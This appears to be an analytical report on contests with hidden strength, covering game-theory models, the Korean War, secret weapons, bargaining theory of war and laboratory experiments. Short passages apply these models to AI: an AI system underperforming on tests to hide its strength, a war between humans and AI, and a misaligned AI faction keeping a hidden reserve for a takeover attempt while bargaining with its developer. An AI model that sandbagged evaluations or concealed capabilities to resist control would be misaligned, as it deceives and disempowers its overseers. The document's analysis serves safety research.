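In a simple example, two firms, one of which has hidden strength, compete in two lottery contests, one after the other. The first prize is worth 1 to each firm and the second is worth D. The hidden firm is equally likely to be as strong as the visible firm or to have no means of competing. After the first contest, the visible firm sees its rival's effort. Winning the first contest gives no advantage in the second, so only information links them.

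A firm that cannot compete makes no effort, so a firm as strong as its rival can appear unable to compete only by making no effort in the first contest. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens in the second.

If the hidden firm fought in the first contest, the visible firm knows it faces an equal. Each then spends a quarter of the second prize, D, and the hidden firm gains D/4. If the hidden firm sat out, the visible firm assigns probability q to the hidden firm being its equal. By the earlier formula for a weak type that gives up, the visible firm spends (q/(1+q))² of the second prize, and a hidden firm of equal strength gains 1/(1+q)² of it. At q = 1/3, the visible firm spends only 6% of the prize and a hidden firm of equal strength gains 56%, compared with 25% if the visible firm knew they were equals.

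An equal firm that sits out the first contest gives up the gain from fighting, which is 1/(1+h)² if the visible firm expects a fight with probability h.

For middling values of D, the equal firm can neither always fight nor always sit out. If it always fought, the visible firm would take absence as proof that there was no rival and spend almost nothing on the second contest, which an equal firm could then win very cheaply. If it always sat out, absence would tell the visible firm nothing. In equilibrium, it sits out just often enough to make both choices equally good:

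1/(1+h)² + D/4 = D/(1+q)².

| Value of the second prize | How often an equal firm sits out the first contest | Chance of an equal rival, after absence | Visible firm's spending on the second contest after absence, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | 0% | almost nothing |
| 1 | 18% | 15% | 2% |
| 2 | 49% | 33% | 6% |
| 3 | 70% | 41% | 9% |
| 6 | always | 50% | 11% |

When the second prize is worth 2, an equal firm that sits out the first contest gives up 0.63 there and gains the same amount in the second. The firm never sits out if the second prize is worth less than about 0.59, and always does if it is worth more than about 5.1.

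The visible firm knows how often an equally strong rival sits out, so its estimates are right on average. Holding back works only because some absent rivals are weak, and it works less well if the visible firm already expects a strong rival. If the chance of an equally strong rival is 80% instead of 50% and the second prize is worth 2, such a rival sits out only a quarter of the time. Even then, the visible firm thinks there is a 50% chance that an absent rival is equally strong.

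An equal firm would be better off if its rival could not watch the first contest. With a second prize worth 2, it gains 1.13 over the two contests, but would gain 1.33 if its first effort were hidden. Its rival, the visible firm, gains 1.91 instead of 1.67 when it can watch, because it often takes the first prize unopposed. Total spending is also lower when the rival can watch, at 0.52 instead of 0.67.

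Münster also finds that total effort is lower than in two unrelated contests. In his model the contestants gain from this, but the prize sometimes goes to a player who values it less, because a player who values it more is holding back. He finds similar results in all-pay contests.

### Who wants to look weak

Under the product rule for one-shot disclosure, the strong type in a lottery contest gains from looking weak only if the product of the two possible strength ratios is below 1. If the product is above 1, as when the hidden side is either equal to its rival or nine times as strong, the strong type has no reason to hold back. The equal type has a reason to fight harder in the first round than the prize justifies, to look stronger than it is.

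In an all-pay contest, even a much stronger player gains by looking weak. Suppose the hidden side is four times as strong as the visible side. If the visible side knows this, the hidden side gains 75% of the prize's value to it. If the visible side instead thinks its rival is only a quarter as strong as itself, it never spends more than a quarter of what the prize is worth to it. The hidden side can then win for certain by matching that amount, and gains 94% of the prize's value to it. In a lottery contest, the same mistake would change nothing, because the visible side spends the same against either rival.

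A weak player in an all-pay contest wants to look strong instead. If it is a quarter as strong as its rival and the rival knows this, it gains nothing on average. If the rival believes the weak player is four times as strong as the rival, the rival stays out three times in four, and a token effort then wins.

*Two-Stage Contests with Private Information* (Kubitz, 2023) studies these incentives in a two-stage all-pay contest. In the only symmetric equilibrium with linear effort costs, contestants of different abilities sometimes produce the same first-stage output (partial pooling). A higher first-stage output never lowers the rival's estimate of a contestant's ability, but it does not always raise it. Surprise victories are therefore possible in the second stage, and their frequency depends on how the prizes are split between the stages and how abilities are distributed.

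### Using an advantage now or saving it

Suppose that using an advantage now would gain a player G but reveal the advantage. A later prize is worth D, and the player expects to gain a share V_hidden of it if its strength is still secret and V_known if it is not. Let s be the chance that the later contest takes place and the secret lasts until then. Saving the advantage pays if

s · D · (V_hidden − V_known) > G.

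If the secret has only an even chance of mattering, the later prize has to be twice as large to justify the same sacrifice. The bracket measures how much the rival can do with the knowledge. If the rival cannot respond, the bracket is zero and the player should use the advantage at once. If the knowledge would discourage the rival, the bracket is negative and the player has a second reason to reveal its strength. The same comparison applies to a boxer in sparring, a general with a new weapon, or an AI system that could underperform on a test.

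### A strong state that makes a small demand

In a crisis between states, the early round may be a negotiation. A strong state can usually get better terms by convincing its opponent that it is strong. But if the talks fail, it would rather fight an opponent that has underestimated it and has not prepared. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) models this dilemma.

The hidden state demands a share of a disputed prize worth 1, and the visible state accepts or rejects. If it rejects, the two states go to war, but the visible state can first spend resources to mobilise more forces. Mobilising is worthwhile only against a strong opponent, so the visible state does it only if it thinks a strong opponent is likely enough.

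His conditions hold, for example, when the hidden state is equally likely to be weak or strong, war lowers each side's payoff by 0.05, and mobilising lowers the visible state's payoff by 0.08.

| Hidden state's chance of winning the war | Visible state has not mobilised | Visible state has mobilised |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 18% |
| Strong | 70% | 50% |

The visible state mobilises if it puts the chance of a strong opponent above one third. In one equilibrium, a weak state always demands 0.42. A strong state demands 0.63 half the time and 0.42 the other half, which Slantchev calls a feint. The visible state rejects the large demand two-thirds of the time and mobilises. It rejects the small demand 40% of the time but does not mobilise, because the chance that a strong state made that demand is exactly one third.

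The strong state gets 0.51 on average from either demand. The large demand brings better terms if the visible state accepts but a harder war if it refuses. The small demand, if accepted, gives the strong state less than the 0.45 it could expect from fighting even a mobilised opponent, so it makes this demand only because the visible state may reject it and go to war unprepared. A weak state does not make the large demand because it would too often end up fighting a mobilised opponent.

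The strong state feints less often when a successful feint would gain it more. If its chance of winning against an unprepared opponent rises from 70% to 80%, the visible state loses more by being unprepared, so it mobilises on weaker suspicion. The strong state's rate of feinting then falls from 50% to 27%.

Slantchev also replaces the fixed odds of winning with a lottery contest in which both sides choose their effort after talks fail. He assumes that the state whose strength is known is stronger than the geometric mean of its opponent's two possible strengths, so a strong opponent wants to look weak. Feints in this version carry no risk of war, because the state with known strength always accepts the small demand. He could not construct an equilibrium in which a feint lures that state into war, and he suspects that this is an artifact of the lottery rule. His result that a feint can lead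 to war, which is the closest match to a surprise attack, therefore rests on the simpler model with fixed odds.

Open debate in a democracy makes it hard for leaders to hide whether they are willing to fight. Slantchev argues that this may force a resolved democratic leader to run a higher risk of war for the same terms, because the leader cannot feign weakness. Many scholars see this openness as an advantage, since it makes threats credible.

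### China's entry into the Korean War

Slantchev's main case is the autumn of 1950, when the United States was deciding whether to send troops into North Korea. American officials concluded that China was unlikely to intervene, partly because they saw no serious preparations for war. China's warnings were also modest, and at one point it indicated that South Korean troops could cross the 38th parallel as long as American troops did not.

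In late November, the American command in the Far East thought that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. General MacArthur, the UN commander, launched an offensive on 24 November that he expected to end the war by Christmas. China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They marched on mountain roads, hid during the day and stood still when aircraft appeared. Their counterattack defeated the offensive.

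The economist Thomas Schelling found China's secrecy in the Korean War hard to explain, because entering openly, early and in force might have persuaded the UN command to stop its advance. Slantchev argues that China could not be sure of deterring the Americans, and that an open mobilisation would have ruined its chances if deterrence failed, because visible troops would have been exposed to air attack and the United States might have committed more forces.

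The modest demand, the hidden army and the unprepared opponent all fit the model. The American reading of China's inaction also fits, since the model implies that a missing signal is slight evidence of weakness. But other explanations fit much of the same evidence. Soldiers who expect to be bombed hide while marching, whatever their government wants the enemy to believe about its strength. In the previous section's terms, China was hiding where its forces were as well as how many it had. Some historians also think that China wanted to fight, in which case it lost nothing by failing to deter the Americans.

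In *An Eye for an Eye*, Shai and Chen instead stress that Beijing repeatedly warned the United States, and ask why the Truman administration took the warnings for deception. If China was trying to signal its resolve and was not believed, its small demand was not a feint. Slantchev notes that his account leaves out domestic politics on both sides, and that war may already have been unavoidable by November. Slantchev (2004) also used China's entry to illustrate an earlier model of military threats, so the case fits more than one mechanism.

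### Secret weapons in peacetime

Some military capabilities lose their value once the enemy learns about them. A navy that discovers how its submarines are being tracked, for example, can change its tactics. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, call these clandestine capabilities. A state must reveal one to impress a rival, but doing so invites countermeasures. Green and Long argue that long peacetime competition gives states more reason to reveal them, because the political gains are immediate and war may never come. Most earlier work had concluded that states have little reason to do so. Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it with another and if they doubt that the rival can counter it.

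Both conditions fit the inequality above. If the state can replace the weapon it reveals, it still has a secret advantage afterward. If the rival cannot counter the weapon, knowing about it helps the rival little. In both cases, V_known is close to V_hidden, so the state loses little in a later war by showing its strength now. Peacetime competition also lowers s, the chance that the decisive round takes place before the secret expires.

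Their Cold War evidence comes from American efforts to find Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. According to Holmes's review (2020, *Article Review 145*), changes in submarine technology made both governments periodically reconsider what to reveal and what to hide. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines patrolled fairly close to the American coast. Later missiles would have let the submarines roam more widely, but they moved closer to home, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them.

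Holmes links this retreat to improvements in Western methods of hunting submarines, which suggests that the Soviet navy was responding to its opponent's strength. He also says that the Soviets had long preferred defence and that longer-range missiles let them act on this preference. We therefore cannot tell from the retreat alone how much the Soviet navy had learned about Western capabilities, or whether the United States gained by letting it know.

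Holmes makes two objections that also apply to the models. First, a state can reveal part of its strength and hide the rest. For example, it can demonstrate that it can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping the missile's technical details secret. Second, a weapon known only to a small circle may fail when it is needed because its users have never practised with it under realistic conditions. Saving an advantage can therefore reduce it, whereas the two-round example assumes that a firm that sits out the first contest is just as strong in the second.

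The strategist Edward Luttwak observed that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns visibly on deck, while American ships stored theirs inside the hull. The American ships were better but looked less impressive, so they may have had less political effect than their strength deserved. This is the drawback of concealment in Green and Long's argument, although here it came from the ships' design, not from a decision to keep a secret.

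Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) reply to Green and Long in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, where they discuss the danger that technology spreads. A secret revealed to impress one rival can also reach others, a risk that two-player models leave out. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken adds American cases, including the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft and a missile defence experiment, to illustrate different ways of revealing a capability for strategic effect.

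### What these cases cannot test

These cases show that the mechanisms are possible, but not how common they are. Historians are most likely to study hidden strength when it is revealed, as it was in Korea. In the numerical example of Slantchev's model, the visible state accepts six in ten of the small demands that strong states make to look weak, and nobody then learns that those states were strong. A study of surprise attacks would miss all of these accepted demands. It would also miss the weak states that make the same small demand, which are two thirds of the states making it in the example.

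The evidence on secret weapons has a similar gap. Scholars can study a capability only after its owner has revealed it or opened the archives, so the sample leaves out weapons that are still secret. It probably also contains few weapons that became obsolete before use, which are the cases where saving an advantage was a mistake.

The models also depend on how much the rival would have prepared if it had known its opponent's strength, which no archive records directly. In Korea, the United States might have responded to an openly mobilised Chinese army by sending more troops, as the feint model requires, or by stopping short of the Chinese border, as Schelling suggested. If it would have stopped, China's secrecy prevented a settlement that China might have preferred to the war.

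## Can hidden strength cause a fight that both sides would rather avoid?

If China's secrecy in 1950 prevented a settlement, an open show of strength might have spared both sides the war. The injured driver and the insurer face the same problem on a smaller scale. By settling before trial, they could share the money they would otherwise spend on lawyers.

### Why sides that agree on the odds should settle

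*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the puzzle with two states dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each. Both therefore prefer any division that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, the first side wins with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides c₁ and c₂. Both then do better than fighting if the first side gets a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂. This range is c₁ + c₂ wide, so a deal both sides prefer to fighting exists whenever fighting costs anything.

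The argument assumes that neither side likes gambling and that the sides can divide the prize. Fearon thinks few disputes between states are indivisible, because states can add money or other issues to a deal, or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently allocated construction contracts by lottery to avoid internal wars.

The range of deals that both sides prefer to war can disappear if they disagree about the odds of winning. If both states are certain of victory, war is worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 gives both that much. Fearon argues that rational sides with the same information should estimate the same odds, so such a disagreement must come from private information. Talking may not resolve it, because each side has a motive to misrepresent its strength. A weak state that passes for a strong one gets better terms. In his account, private information leads to war only when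 combined with this motive. His other main explanation for war is that a side may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain.

A state that cannot trust its rival's claims has to choose between a large offer and a small one. Powell (2006) describes this as a trade-off between risk and return, because a larger offer is more likely to avert war but leaves the state with less. Suppose that, in the dispute over $100, the rival would win a war either 30% or 70% of the time. War is then worth $10 to the weak type and $50 to the strong type. If the state offers $50, both types accept and it keeps $50. If it offers $10, a weak rival accepts and the state keeps $90, but a strong rival fights, and war is worth only $10 to the state. If the chance of a strong rival is below 50%, the small offer is better on average, so the state knowingly risks war.

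### When no settlement can guarantee peace

A mediator might do better than a single offer. Bester and Wärneryd (2006), in *Conflict and the Social Contract*, ask whether any procedure could rule out a fight. In their model, both sides have already built up their strength, in arms or in evidence, and choose no further effort once the fight starts. In the simplest version, which Wärneryd sets out, each side is weak with probability q and strong otherwise, and knows only its own type. A strong side always beats a weak one, and two sides of the same type are equally likely to win. The winner of a fight gets only a fraction θ of the prize.

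The mediator asks both sides how strong they are and then either divides the prize or lets them fight, under rules that both accepted beforehand. This covers every form of bargaining, however elaborate, because a weak side can always copy the moves of a strong one. Suppose the rules never lead to a fight. The limit on θ follows in three steps:

1. Lying costs nothing, because nobody ever has to fight. If strong sides received more on average, weak sides would claim to be strong. Both types must therefore expect the same share.
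2. A strong side that rejects the settlement beats a weak rival for certain and a strong one half the time. Its expected gain from fighting is qθ + (1 − q)θ/2, which equals θ(1 + q)/2.
3. The settlement has to give each side at least this much, since either may be strong. Both shares have to fit into a prize worth 1, so θ(1 + q) can be at most 1.

A settlement that always keeps the peace therefore exists only if

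θ ≤ 1/(1 + q).

When this condition holds, an equal split is enough.

| Chance q that a side is weak | Strong side's chance of beating an unknown rival | Least share of the prize that fighting must destroy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 17% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 80% | 90% | 44% |
| 95% | 97.5% | 49% |

With q = 0.8, for example, the limit is 1/1.8, or 0.556, so fighting has to destroy at least 44% of the prize. Peace is harder to guarantee when rivals are probably weak because a strong side then expects to win nine fights in ten and wants a correspondingly large share, which the mediator cannot give to two strong sides at once. When most sides are strong, a strong side expects a nearly even fight and accepts about half. Bester and Wärneryd compare this to the Roman writer Vegetius's advice that whoever wants peace should prepare for war.

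The requirement is weaker when strength is less decisive. If a strong side beats a weak one with probability w, the limit becomes 1/(1 + q(2w − 1)). With q and w both at 0.8, fighting has to destroy only 32% of the prize.

Fights can be rare even when peace cannot be guaranteed. Bester and Wärneryd also work out the rules that make fights as rare as possible when both sides are in the same position. The table applies their formulas to a fight that destroys a fifth of the prize.

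| Chance q that a side is weak | Weak against strong: chance of a fight | Strong against strong: chance of a fight | Overall chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 71% | 100% | 27% |
| 95% | 74% | 100% | 7% |

At q = 0.8, two weak sides split the prize evenly and two strong sides always fight. A weak and a strong side fight 71% of the time, and otherwise the strong side gets 80% of the prize. The weak side always loses these fights, but without them weak sides would claim to be strong. As q rises further, a strong side becomes slightly more likely to fight a weak one, but fights become less common overall because there are fewer strong sides.

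### Settling before a lottery contest

In a lottery contest, both sides have a further reason to settle because fighting takes effort. In *Settlement under the threat of conflict*, Sjöberg (2014) studies two players who can accept or reject a division of the prize before such a contest, when only one player's value for the prize is secret. Some division keeps the peace if the contest gains of the player whose value is known and of the strongest possible type of the other player add up to no more than the prize.

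In the quarter-or-equal example, these gains are 0.459 and 0.327, which leaves about a fifth of the prize to share. In the equal-or-nine example, they are 0.102 and 0.735, so a peaceful division also exists. No such division exists if the hidden side is probably equal but might be vastly stronger. If the hidden side has a 90% chance of being equal and a 10% chance of being 100 times as strong, the visible side expects 0.206 and the strong type 0.907, which add up to more than the whole prize. If the two types are equally likely, the gains add up to just under 1, so a settlement is barely possible. These sums assume that the visible side would learn nothing from a refusal to settle.

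Sjöberg finds, in line with Bester and Wärneryd, that settlement becomes easier if a visible side that thinks it is the favourite learns that its rival is probably stronger than it thought. He applies this to the dispute over drilling for oil off Lofoten in Norway, where one estimate valued the oil at 105 billion kroner and the fishing industry at 25 billion. A study that raised the expected value of the fishery, or of the unspoilt landscape, could make both sides more willing to agree on compensation. Greater uncertainty about the hidden side's value has no clear effect on the chance of settlement, because it makes the contest worse for the visible side but better for the hidden side.

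### Would rational rivals notice their mistake?

Wärneryd reports an objection by Fey and Ramsay, who argue that two states facing each other on a battlefield should realise that at least one of them has misjudged the odds, since otherwise they would not both be willing to fight. Suppose q and θ are both 0.8. A strong side expects to gain 0.72 from fighting an unknown rival. If it learns from the rival's readiness to fight that the rival is strong too, its expected gain falls to 0.40, and both sides would rather split the prize.

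However, if turning up for battle earned an even split, weak sides would turn up too, and readiness to fight would no longer prove strength. Wärneryd makes a similar reply to the suggestion that rivals should share what they know. Sharing information gives them reasons to lie, and the mediator's problem already takes this into account. The objection is strongest when either side can back down at the last moment. In the model of Bester and Wärneryd, one side's refusal is enough to start a fight.

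Spying could replace talk as a way to learn a rival's strength. Bester and Wärneryd find that better information about a rival makes a peaceful settlement easier, as long as extra strength brings diminishing returns. But in their model, both sides can make binding agreements. Wärneryd cites a paper by Bernard showing that without such agreements, espionage may raise the risk of conflict, because spies will detect any imbalance of power. A state that is unsure of its neighbour's strength may leave it alone, then attack once it learns that the neighbour is weak. If the neighbour could offer an enforceable treaty, it could give up some territory to avoid the attack.

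### Uncertainty that a side creates itself

So far we have assumed that chance decides how strong each side is. But states choose how much to arm, and the political scientists Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori argue in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008) that states have reasons to keep rivals unsure of their strength, even though this risks war.

Suppose two sides contest a prize worth 1, and the hidden side can secretly arm at a cost of 0.1. It wins a fight half the time if armed and never if unarmed. Fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, so a fight is worth 0.4 to an armed hidden side. The visible side then makes one settlement offer. If it were sure that the hidden side had armed, it would offer 0.4, which the hidden side could collect without arming. If it were sure that the hidden side had not armed, it would offer nothing, and the hidden side would do better to arm and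 fight.

Neither side can therefore be predictable. In equilibrium, the hidden side arms two times in three, the visible side offers 0.4 three times in four, and they fight one time in six. On average, the hidden side gains 0.3 and the visible side 0.6, the same as if arms were public. Neither side benefits from the secrecy, but without inspection the hidden side cannot prove whether it has armed.

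Wärneryd adds that a nation may want to hide its current capability while it builds up, although rivals may then take its silence as a sign of weakness.

### War between humans and AI systems

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's argument to AI systems that have broadly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with people's. He thinks the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win. Scores on multiple-choice tests do not show how likely an AI system is to win a war. The two sides have no earlier wars to learn from, and the outcome might depend on control of information instead of territory. People also know little about how AI systems make decisions, and the systems may behave differently outside the conditions of their training.

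Goldstein acknowledges that the two sides may still agree on the odds if victory is equally hard for both to predict. He therefore adds that humans and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently, that many people may dismiss the idea that an AI system could be a serious opponent, and that bluffing may work better when so much is uncertain. In Fearon's terms, the danger comes from AI systems knowing things about their own strength that people do not. If the systems knew no more about their strength than their developers did, the uncertainty alone would not prevent a settlement.

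He proposes monitoring AI capabilities more closely and designing AI systems to analyse information as humans do. Monitoring directly reduces private information, although it helps less if a system can underperform on tests. Bernard's point about spying also applies, since accurate measurements make a weak side safer only if the other side will keep its agreements.

Goldstein's other main concern is commitment. Suppose humans and an AI compete for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war now would settle both periods, and fighting destroys a fifth of whatever is at stake. Humans would win 70% of the time now but only 10% of the time in the second period. War now gives them an expected 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12. If they wait, the AI can hold them to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 in the second period, so even with the whole first prize they would get only 1.08. They attack, although both sides know the exact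 odds and peace would save 0.4. Humans would accept peace if they could count on a larger share of the second prize, but nothing would make the AI keep such a promise once it was strong.

Rapid growth in AI capabilities could produce such shifts, and Goldstein suggests capping that growth. He cites later work by Fearon showing that rational rivals can often bargain their way through gradual shifts in power, which makes sudden shifts more dangerous. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* makes a similar case about states racing to build superintelligent AI, and also gives commitment problems more weight than private information.

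### Disclosure with conditions

AI systems might be better than states at proving things about themselves. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers whether this would prevent costly fights between AI systems with general abilities (AGIs). Clifton adds a third main cause of conflict to Fearon's two. Sides may commit in advance to incompatible demands because neither knows what the other will commit to. Greater openness does not remove this danger.

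In the simplest model, the problem disappears if both sides can verify each other's strength and enforce an agreement. They could then divide the prize according to each side's chance of winning a fight, so that a strong side gets everything against a weak one and equally matched sides get half each. With q and θ at 0.8, a strong side would expect 0.9 from the agreement, compared with 0.72 from fighting, and a weak side would expect 0.4, compared with 0.32.

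However, proving strength can also expose a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country whose army may be strong or weak and which has a vulnerable point in one of two places. Its opponent won't risk a surprise attack without knowing which. Inspectors assessing the army would also learn where the weak point is, so a strong country may refuse inspection and end up at war. The unravelling that pushes litigants to disclose does not occur here.

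DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is for each side to submit a program that reads the other side's program, then chooses what to reveal and how to act. Each program reveals its side's secrets only if the other program is committed to the agreed settlement and to not exploiting the secrets. Otherwise it withholds them and punishes the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each type at least what it could secure against opponents who punish it without revealing their secrets. This includes outcomes in which nothing is wasted.

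The theorem gives an upper limit on what such programs could do, and DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that current systems lacked the necessary abilities. Clifton thinks that early AGIs might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can build transparent successors, or might fall behind a rival if they spent time building them. Partial progress could make matters worse, for example if actors whose threats had become more credible made threats more often.

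### Deals with a faction that may keep a reserve

A developer might try to buy off a misaligned AI faction. How the faction's hidden holdings affect such a deal depends on what the developer is buying. If it pays for evidence, such as a demonstration of code that the faction has sabotaged, it can check that evidence on delivery, and the evidence is worth the money even if the faction has other secrets. The developer can also check some kinds of work quickly, though it may not know for years whether a piece of safety research was sound.

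A promise to surrender holdings is much harder to check. A faction can prove that it has something by handing it over, but it can't prove in the same way that it has nothing left. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden reserve. If a search that would detect a reserve half the time finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 18%. This problem doesn't arise when a side wants a larger share of a prize, because it only has to prove its strength.

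Suppose that, without a deal, a faction would try to seize a prize worth 1 from a developer. The attempt would have a 10% chance of success and would destroy a fifth of the prize either way. On average, it would leave the faction with 0.08 and the developer with 0.72. The developer would therefore offer up to 0.28 of the prize for a full surrender, and the faction would accept anything above 0.08.

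Now suppose the faction can secretly keep enough for the same attempt. The developer pays s in advance, finds the reserve with probability d, and then seizes it and takes the payment back. Cheating is worth (1 − d)(s + 0.08) to the faction and honest surrender is worth s, so the faction surrenders only if

s ≥ 0.08 · (1 − d)/d.

If the chance of detection is 50%, a price of 0.08 is enough. At 25%, the price rises to 0.24. Below about 22%, it exceeds the 0.28 that the developer is willing to pay, so there is no deal, even though both sides would gain from one they could enforce.

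The developer could instead pay only after a long period without an attack. A faction with a reserve would then lose the payment if it attacked, so any payment above 0.08 would prevent an attack even if the developer never found the reserve. But the faction would have to trust the developer. An AI system generally cannot enforce a contract in court, and its developer controls much of what it sees, so it may doubt that the offer is real or that anyone will honour it. The developer may also lack the authority to promise what the faction wants, and an agreement with one AI system might not bind the others. Opening negotiations is also risky for the faction because it reveals that the faction exists.

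Delayed payment also works only while the reserve stays small. If the faction could secretly raise its chance of success from 10% to 40%, an attack would be worth 0.32 to it, more than the developer's highest offer under the original odds. The developer would then have to keep raising the payment to match a threat it could not see.

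## Do people in experiments behave as the models predict?

Every result so far assumes that players work out their best replies and expect their rivals to do the same. Economists test this assumption in the laboratory by giving students points that convert into money and letting them spend the points on a chance of winning a prize.

### Contests with known strengths

People usually spend more than the models predict. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed a large sample of studies and found that median spending was 72% above equilibrium. If two equal players in a lottery contest overspent by that much, each would spend 43% of the prize instead of 25%, and each player's expected gain would fall from 25% of the prize to 7%. He also found that people in identical positions behave very differently.

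In all-pay contests, overspending is common with more than two players but less consistent with two. Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006), in *All-pay auctions*, had subjects play repeatedly for a prize that was worth the same to everyone. In equilibrium, total spending equals the value of the prize on average, however many people play. The subjects spent far more, and in the early rounds total spending depended strongly on the number of players.

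The models are better at predicting whether effort rises or falls when conditions change than at predicting how much effort people make. Sheremeta reports in a later review that most predictions about the direction of change hold in the laboratory, even though participants overspend. One of these is the discouragement effect, in which unequal players try less hard than equal ones.

Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, tested Dixit's claim that a favourite who moves first spends more than it would if both sides moved at once. The favourites in their experiment did spend more, and the underdogs often chose the best reply to what they saw. Together the two sides used up significantly more of the prize than in an ordinary equilibrium, just as total spending rises in the earlier example of a favourite who moves first.

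### Private strength in lottery contests

When students choose their efforts at the same time and each knows only their own cost, they spend more than the models predict, whatever their cost. With two players, the models predict less effort when costs are private than when both know that their costs are the same, but in the laboratory the difference is too small to detect. With four players, those with high costs do try less hard when they may be facing stronger rivals. The share of players who spend nothing ranges from about 10%, when two players cannot see each other's costs, to about 27%, when four players can see everyone's costs and those with high costs know how far behind they are.

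In *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista had 176 University of South Carolina students play 30 rounds of a lottery contest, in pairs that changed each round. Both players received 1,000 points per round. The first mover chose how many to spend on the contest, and the second mover saw that amount before choosing their own. Three rounds drawn at random counted towards earnings, at $1 per 200 points. Students earned $20.83 on average, including $5 for turning up.

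In one group, the prize was worth 500 points to both players. In a second, each player's value was drawn at random between 100 and 900, and both players saw both values. In a third, the values were drawn the same way, but each player saw only their own.

| Average points spent | Equilibrium | Rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal values, first mover | 125 | 452 | 251 |
| Equal values, second mover | 125 | 354 | 208 |
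| Different public values, first mover | 138 | 308 | 243 |
| Different public values, second mover | 89 | 288 | 208 |
| Different private values, first mover | 128 | 326 | 240 |
| Different private values, second mover | 104 | 282 | 198 |

Spending fell with practice, but in the last 15 rounds it was still between 1.7 and 2.3 times the predicted amount. With equal values, each player should have gained 125 points per round, but in those rounds second movers gained 55 and first movers lost 14.

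This overspending obscured any effect of secrecy. Keeping values private should have raised the two players' total spending by about 2%, from 228 points to 232. In the later rounds, total spending was instead about 3% lower with private values (439 points compared with 451), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Subjects overspent by about 200 points per pair, more than 40 times the predicted effect of secrecy. An experiment of this size therefore cannot confirm or refute predictions of small changes in total effort, such as those in the earlier examples.

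Private values didn't clearly help either player. In equilibrium, they should have reduced the first mover's average gain by 9 points and the second mover's by 16. Instead, first movers did 18 points better and second movers 28 points worse, but both differences could be due to chance.

Brookins and colleagues argue that subjects followed rules of thumb. On average, first movers spent half of what the prize was worth to them. Every type overspends under this rule, but weak types overspend by a larger proportion. With private values, a first mover who values the prize at 200 should spend 25 points, but half the value is 100, four times as much. One who values it at 900 should spend 252, but half the value is 450, about 1.8 times as much.

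A first mover who followed the rule exactly would also ignore what they knew about their rival. In equilibrium, a first mover who values the prize at 500 should spend 69 points against a rival known to value it at 900, 208 against one known to value it at 300, and 133 if the rival's value is secret. The rule gives 250 in all three cases, so the rival would neither gain nor lose by hiding their strength.

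Second movers faced an easier decision, since they knew how much their rival had spent. Whatever the prize was worth to them, they often either spent so little that their chance of winning was below 10%, or matched or slightly exceeded the first mover's spending. Suppose the prize is worth 500 points to a second mover and the first mover has spent 250. The best reply is to spend 104, which gains 43 on average. Staying out gains nothing, and matching the 250 gains nothing on average, because an even chance of winning 500 is worth 250. Uncertainty about the opponent cannot explain these mistakes, because the first mover's spending was all that second movers needed to know about their rival.

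In these experiments, either both players had private information or neither did. Rentschler studied the case with one informed side by running auctions in which the prize was worth the same to everyone but only some bidders had a private signal of its value. Informed bidders tended to bid above equilibrium and uninformed ones below it. But losing bidders paid nothing, so the uninformed had less to fear from losing than the insurer or the mining company in the earlier examples.

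### All-pay contests with private ability

In all-pay contests, weak and strong players depart from equilibrium in opposite directions. *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations* (Müller and Schotter, 2010) tests a theory of how a company should divide prize money among its workers. In equilibrium, effort rises smoothly with ability. In the experiment, low-ability workers made little or no effort and high-ability workers tried too hard, but these errors offset each other, so average effort was consistent with the theory.

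Theory predicts that private information widens the gap in effort between weak and strong players in an all-pay contest. If real players widen it further than predicted, the weaker player wins even less often than in equilibrium, and hiding players' strength does not help the weaker one.

In *Behavior in all-pay auctions with incomplete information*, Noussair and Silver (2006) also gave each subject a private value for the prize. Total spending was significantly higher than in equilibrium, and higher than in a similar experiment in which only the winner paid. Subjects moved closer to equilibrium over time.

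*Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests* reports that subjects made the same very low and very high efforts whether the prize had a common value, a different private value for each person, or a mixture of the two. When the value was common, they often spent more than the prize was worth on average to someone who won it. Unlike the uninformed mining company in the earlier example, many people do not allow for the winner's curse.

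### Deciding whether to enter

A person who stays out of a real contest can spend the time and money on something else. Aycinena and Rentschler (2016), in *Endogenous entry in contests with incomplete information*, asked whether so many people would still make almost no effort if entering meant giving up a payment. In their experiment, subjects saw what the prize was worth to them and how much they would give up by entering, then all decided at the same time whether to enter.

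The models predict that telling people how many rivals they will face should not change how many enter or how much they spend in total. In *Entry in contests with incomplete information*, Aycinena and Rentschler report that far more people entered than predicted whether or not they would learn the number of rivals, and that more entered when they would. Average spending was about the same in both cases.

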